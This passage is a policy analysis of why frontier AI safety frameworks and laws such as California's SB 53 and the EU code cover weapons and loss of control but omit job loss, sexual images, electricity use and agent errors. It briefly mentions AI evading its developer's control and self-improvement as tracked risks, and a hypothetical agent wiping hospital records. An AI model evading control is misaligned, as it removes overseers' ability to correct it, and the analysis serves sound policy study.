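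OpenAI's framework doesn't track errors like these. A limit on the rate of invented references might have made them less likely, but any realistic limit would be above zero, and a report with a hundred references can contain a false one even if the model is right 99% of the time. Deloitte could have found the mistakes by looking up its own sources, which would have cost much less than delaying a model release. The case is therefore weak evidence against OpenAI's framework. An agent that makes a mistake while running equipment or moving money would be a harder case, because there may be no draft to check.

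### Young workers

The evidence on jobs is strongest for people starting their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. It did not find a general loss of jobs.

Findings from France and Canada are weaker. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), the Banque de France reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that the total number employed has not clearly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth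 hiring decline* (2026). This suggests that something other than AI, such as a weak economy, explains at least part of the Canadian decline.

A threshold for employment probably wouldn't have changed these figures, because they reflect the decisions of thousands of employers. If Anthropic had held back a model because of its likely effect on junior programmers, many of those employers could have bought a similar one from OpenAI or Google. A promise to publish early estimates would have been more useful, because the national studies describe changes that had been under way for years. Students choosing a course in 2023 would have benefited from knowing which entry-level tasks the next models could do. But nobody has shown that such a warning would have kept more young people in work.

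### Electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that the figure would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). AI would then add nearly 390 terawatt-hours to annual demand. The projection depends on how many planned data centres companies build.

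Ordinary chatbot use can explain very little of this growth. At Google's estimate of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text prompt, ten billion prompts a day would use less than 1 terawatt-hour a year. Most of the new demand must come from heavier work, such as training, video and agents that run for hours. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributes, because companies don't publish the split.

An energy limit in a company's framework could make its training runs more efficient, or at least reveal how much energy they use. It would have little effect on total electricity use, which depends on how much the whole industry builds, and a company that saved electricity on one model might use it on the next. Physical limits are stronger for now, and the agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to hold back growth.

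## Why the frameworks stop where they do

Companies have published some of their reasons for keeping their lists of risks short. The fullest statement comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI has also published the criteria it uses to decide which risks to track. More recently, the EU and California have written their own lists, which gives companies another reason not to extend theirs.

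### The Frontier Model Forum's case

The Forum says that many developers already have policies covering a broad range of risks. In its view, a framework adds scrutiny for dangers that ordinary risk management may not handle. It considers frameworks "especially valuable" for risks with four features:

- The model adds danger beyond what people could already do with existing tools, such as search engines.
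- The harm could be severe for many people or cost tens of billions of dollars.
- There is a credible path from the model to the harm, even if it is an unlikely one.
- The harm could happen instantly or be impossible to reverse.

Most of the argument depends on the last feature. A company can notice a harm that builds up slowly and change course, but it can't recall a pathogen that someone has released. A promise made in advance is most useful when there will be no time to react, which is a sound reason to start with weapons. But this shows only where frameworks help most, and the Forum doesn't argue that a promise about fraud, for example, would be useless.

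The Forum also argues that governments generally acknowledge the extreme risks, while culture may shape how people see other risks from AI. Countries do judge some sexual content and political persuasion differently. But culture matters much less for fraud and child abuse material, which are crimes almost everywhere, or for mass unemployment, which governments of all kinds try to avoid.

The Forum says a consensus is emerging around three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Its evidence is that every member's framework includes at least two of them. Since the members wrote those frameworks, the overlap shows that they made similar choices but doesn't show whether those choices were good. The companies also borrow from one another. For example, OpenAI notes that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria.

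It can be hard to find out how a company chose the risk domains in its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind attributed its domains to "early research" into which areas were most likely to lead to severe harm. The institute found no formal method in the framework for identifying those domains.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's test is more exact. It comes from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was still applying in September 2026. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five criteria:

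- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI has, or can build, tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with the same kind of attacker, using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of this baseline.
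- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or no feasible remedy can prevent it.

Four of these roughly match the Forum's features. The other, "measurable", can exclude a risk for a reason unrelated to how dangerous it is. For example, OpenAI leaves nuclear weapons untracked partly because so much of the subject is classified.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. That excludes dangers that nobody has yet described and dangers that OpenAI can describe but not measure.

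OpenAI partly addresses this with its Research Categories, where it promises to study how the harm could happen, improve the measurements and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. This helps with dangers that are hard to measure, but not with those nobody at OpenAI has thought of.

### Three harms put through the criteria

OpenAI has not published an assessment of job loss, sexual images or agents' errors against these criteria. The entries below are based only on the wording of the criteria, and some could reasonably be different.

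| Criterion | Mass job loss | Sexual images of real people | An agent mistakenly wipes a hospital's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Not for harm on OpenAI's scale | Only if many hospitals use the same agent |
| Measurable | Partly | Yes | Poorly |
| Severe | Yes, if lost wages count | Probably not | Not at one hospital |
| Net new | Probably | Depends on the baseline | No |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

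Job loss meets most of the criteria. Millions of lost jobs could cost enough to count as severe. Tests of work tasks measure a relevant ability, although the number of people affected depends on employers' decisions. The risk is also relatively new, since few companies could have automated much of their customer support at today's prices with the tools available in 2021.

Job losses don't meet the last criterion because they are neither instant nor impossible to remedy. An employer might buy an AI support agent in March, stop hiring in the summer and cut staff the following year, which gives a government time to respond with benefits or retraining.

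Even so, the wording doesn't exclude job loss as clearly as the label suggests. OpenAI asks whether people feel the harm immediately "once realized". Once four million people are out of work, they feel the harm immediately, however long the job losses took to build up. OpenAI presumably means harm that arrives quickly, but the definition doesn't say so. A remedy can also be feasible even if no government adopts it.

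Severity is the main obstacle to covering sexual images under OpenAI's framework. Even Grok's estimated 3 million sexualised images did not come close to causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm also includes "grave injury", but OpenAI doesn't say whether that covers psychological injury. If it does, a few thousand badly harmed victims would be enough to meet the threshold.

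The images fit other criteria better. Testers can easily measure what a model will produce, and a victim can't delete a picture that strangers have saved. Whether the harm is net new depends on the baseline. Cheap, realistic editing of anyone's photograph is new compared with the tools of 2021, but not compared with the image generators that anyone can download today.

An AI agent that wiped a hospital's records would fail the net-new test, because a careless administrator or a bad script could have done the same in 2021. Faults in ordinary software have also hit many organisations at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals.

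The agent's mistake is also hard to measure under OpenAI's criterion, which calls for tests of abilities that track the potential for harm. A more able agent may make fewer mistakes, but its users may also trust it with more records, so a higher score could mean either less danger or more danger.

Relaxing one criterion would therefore not make OpenAI's framework cover all three harms. If OpenAI lowered its severity threshold, sexual images might qualify, but job loss would still be too slow and the agent's mistake would still not be new.

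OpenAI applies the criteria more generously to AI self-improvement, which it does track. It describes the risk as a hard-to-track acceleration in AI's abilities that could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". The path from that acceleration to thousands of deaths is much less specific than the path from an AI support agent to unemployed support staff. Tracking self-improvement may still be right, given how bad a loss of control could be. But in tracking it, OpenAI uses judgement about which uncertain harms to take seriously, and it could do the same for other risks.

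Readers also can't tell whether the five criteria led OpenAI to remove persuasion from its framework or OpenAI wrote them with that decision in mind. OpenAI introduced the criteria and removed persuasion in the same revision, and it didn't go through the criteria one by one to explain the removal.

The criteria also don't rank risks by importance. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) stated in its headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk, but OpenAI claimed only that the risk didn't belong in this particular policy.

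OpenAI could make job loss a Research Category without changing any of the five criteria. It would only need to accept that AI's ability to do people's work could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI would then be promising to improve measurement and publish what it could, which is close to the weakest version of the commitment on job loss described earlier.

### Arguments for a short list

One argument for leaving out systemic risks is that these risks arise from the choices of many people and organisations. OpenAI makes this argument about persuasion, and Bengio and colleagues lend it some support when they remark that layered safeguards may be less effective against systemic risks.

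But weapons risks depend on many people too. A terrorist still has to obtain materials, and health services affect how many people die. OpenAI tracks the risk anyway because its model could contribute to an attack. Other people's involvement is a good reason to choose a different response, such as warning a government, but it doesn't justify doing nothing.

It may also be that no single model crosses a threshold. Each new model might do slightly more of an accountant's work than the last, so none clearly causes the accountant to lose the job. This follows from the Forum's emphasis on the danger a model adds to what already exists.

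The Forum acknowledges that this approach may allow "risk creep". A fixed baseline, like the one OpenAI uses for biological weapons, avoids the problem, though the Forum warns that it could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline for accounting tasks would show the total change, and a company could publish the result with little harm to its competitive position.

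The best argument for a short list is that a longer one would dilute attention. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude. The Forum adds that the nuclear, finance and national security sectors also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. Attention is scarce, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI's staff had several warnings beforehand and still let the tests continue, and a longer list of risks to assess would hardly have helped them.

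However, a company can rank risks without dropping the lower ones, as Google DeepMind did when it added levels for significant but not severe harm, with lighter duties. A study of jobs would also need labour economists, not the people who guard against bioweapons. The worry about dilution is a convincing reason not to treat fraud the same way as a pandemic, but a much weaker reason not to measure fraud and publish the figure.

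### Arguments for a longer list

Critics of the short lists can reply that companies shouldn't choose which risks bind them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that the planning stage, when an organisation sets its scope and criteria, also determines which impacts it emphasises, whom it consults and how it measures success. A company that starts with catastrophes will consult experts on weapons and hacking, and may never hear from people who work with victims of sexual images. The paper also finds that new safety practices in frontier AI often don't match established risk management.

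The companies make the final decision about which risks their frameworks cover. They can argue that somebody has to set the scope and that they don't do it alone. OpenAI says it uses feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government where appropriate, and the Forum says companies can add or amend risks as understanding improves. These practices are reasonable, but an outside expert who thinks OpenAI should track fraud can only advise it to do so and has no recourse if it declines.

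Slow harms can also be severe. Bengio and colleagues list risks to the labour market and human autonomy alongside weapons, and warn that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable. One possible reply, based on the Forum's argument about speed, is that people have time to see slow harms coming.

That reply works only if somebody is watching and can act. Some slow harms are also hard to undo. A graduate who can't find a first job at 22, for example, may have trouble making up the lost experience later. Pandemics develop faster than unemployment, which is a good reason to prepare for them first, but not a reason to ignore unemployment.

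Companies also have information that nobody else has. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on California's AI law, takes this as a premise and notes that frontier AI companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. For example, a developer can test an unreleased model on an accountant's tasks months before a labour ministry knows the model exists.

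One fair objection is that a company sees only its own customers, and a customer who uses a model for accounting hasn't necessarily dismissed an accountant. Another is that companies already publish some of these data without any obligation in a framework, as Anthropic does in its Economic Index. The second objection is weaker because a company can stop publishing voluntary data at any time, including when the results become embarrassing. The companies' data are therefore a strong reason to require publication, but a much weaker reason to set a threshold that would hold back a release.

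### What the EU's code asks for

Companies no longer have an entirely free choice, because the EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing it is optional, and Meta declined in July 2025.

The Act defines systemic risk differently from the Report. Under the Act, the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

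The code requires signatories always to assess four risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and to look for others. Its examples of what to consider include the environment, privacy, economic security, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images.

On paper, this search covers more of the Report's risks than any of the twelve frameworks does. Mass job loss could qualify as a threat to economic security or to society as a whole, and several risks from the January 2025 edition appear under nearly the same names.

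In practice, the legal definition gives companies a way to exclude most of these risks again. Electricity use depends on how a company trains and runs a model, so it is hard to describe as specific to the model's capabilities. Generating sexual images doesn't require a particularly capable model. A signatory could consider both risks, conclude that neither meets the definition, and still have followed the code. Job loss would be harder to exclude on these grounds, because the most capable models can replace the most work.

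So far, the search for further risks has added little that the public can see. OpenAI's compliance framework lists only the four specified risks. Anthropic's describes the same four areas, though it groups loss of control with sabotage. The companies may discuss other risks in the fuller documents they send to the EU's AI Office.

### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's storage, use or deployment, will materially contribute to a certain amount of harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must arise from a single incident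 in which the model does at least one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The required amount of harm is small compared with the level the companies use. The British government's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites as a model for sorting risks by severity, uses a level closer to the companies'.

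| Source | Deaths or injuries | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to many people | Tens of billions of dollars |
| UK National Risk Register ("catastrophic") | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property, in one incident |

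However, the other conditions in SB 53 make it narrow. Job loss doesn't fit, because wages are not property in the ordinary sense, layoffs at many firms are not a single incident, and replacing workers isn't on the list of conduct. The sexual images Grok generated wouldn't fit either. If an agent's mistake disrupted hospitals and killed 60 people, the harm would be large enough, but the agent would not have attacked anyone, committed one of the listed crimes or clearly evaded control.

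The definition omits manipulation and covers cyberattacks more narrowly than most of the frameworks do. Its cyberattack clause includes only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs a model through each stage of an attack on a power grid, the gang's oversight might put the attack outside that clause.

### A framework written for the law

Legal requirements clearly shaped Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework*. According to Zhu, the passage committing Anthropic to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update follows SB 53 almost word for word. The framework also describes the risk tiers, how Anthropic protects model weights, and how it responds to safety incidents.

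The table compares the two laws' lists with the risks for which Anthropic has thresholds or tiers.

| Risk | SB 53 | EU code | Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | Yes |
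| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No | Since March 2026 |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Job loss | No | Not specified | No | No |

Anthropic's compliance framework covers more than its voluntary policy in three rows of the table. The list of risks that Anthropic announced first fitted California's law. Anthropic later added manipulation, and the EU code is the most likely reason, since California's law does not require companies to assess that risk.

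The law also makes promises harder to break. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that developers would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Anthropic is too optimistic when it argues that the law ensures companies can't quietly abandon their commitments later, because a company can leave a lot out of its justification for a revision.

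Penalties may also discourage companies from promising more than the law requires in their compliance frameworks. If Anthropic added job loss to its compliance framework, it might face a fine for breaking a promise that no law required. The same promise in its voluntary policy would carry less legal risk.

There is no direct evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has left out a risk for this reason, but both divide their documents along these lines. Anthropic says its voluntary policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

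### Has the law widened the lists or fixed them?

The law has widened coverage of severe risks. Because of it, Anthropic has public tiers for risks that its main policy doesn't track, and OpenAI again lists manipulation as a risk. These additions are worth having, and companies can't drop them as easily as voluntary promises.

For the Report's other risks, the law has mostly confirmed the companies' choices, partly because lawmakers built on what companies were already doing. Anthropic says the frameworks required by the EU code build on its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and it describes SB 53 as formalising existing practice. OpenAI considers legal requirements, among other things, when it identifies risks. If companies left a risk out of their early frameworks, lawmakers could therefore leave it out of the law, which would give companies a reason to keep omitting it.

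It was sensible for lawmakers to build on existing practice because they could then be fairly sure that companies were able to do what the law required. But they could still go further, as the EU code did by requiring companies to address the risk of manipulation when few frameworks covered it.

*Trust but Verify* explains how California's law relies on companies to design suitable risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies powers to check what the companies say. Singer and colleagues see this as a way to avoid choosing between acting too early and waiting too long, because the law is supposed to produce evidence for later policies.

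This is a good plan for the risks the definition covers. If OpenAI says its safeguards stop users from getting help with a pathogen, California can ask for the evidence. But the law doesn't require companies to assess the risks to jobs or from companion apps, so it won't produce comparable evidence about them. In a few years, legislators could know a great deal about cyberattacks and still lack the data to write a rule on employment.

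Singer and colleagues recommend next steps that would mostly deepen the current approach. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They also report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so California's idea of what a framework is for may spread.

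The group is well informed but has some ties to the institutions it discusses. Scott Singer, the lead writer, and Stephen Clare helped write the Report's 2026 edition. After their work on *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another writer, joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the group, joined OpenAI.

A federal law might follow the same pattern. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules covering four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, the large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research. The plan, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, would require developers to test their models and publish summaries of the results. Anthropic addressed displaced workers in a separate policy proposal. A law covering those four risks would be stricter than California's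 but cover fewer kinds of risk than the EU code, because it would leave out manipulation.

Of the existing rules, the EU code makes it easiest to add a risk. California would have to change its definition of a catastrophe before companies had to assess job loss. The EU code's signatories already have to look beyond the four specified risks, so the AI Office could ask a company which other risks it considered and why it rejected job loss.
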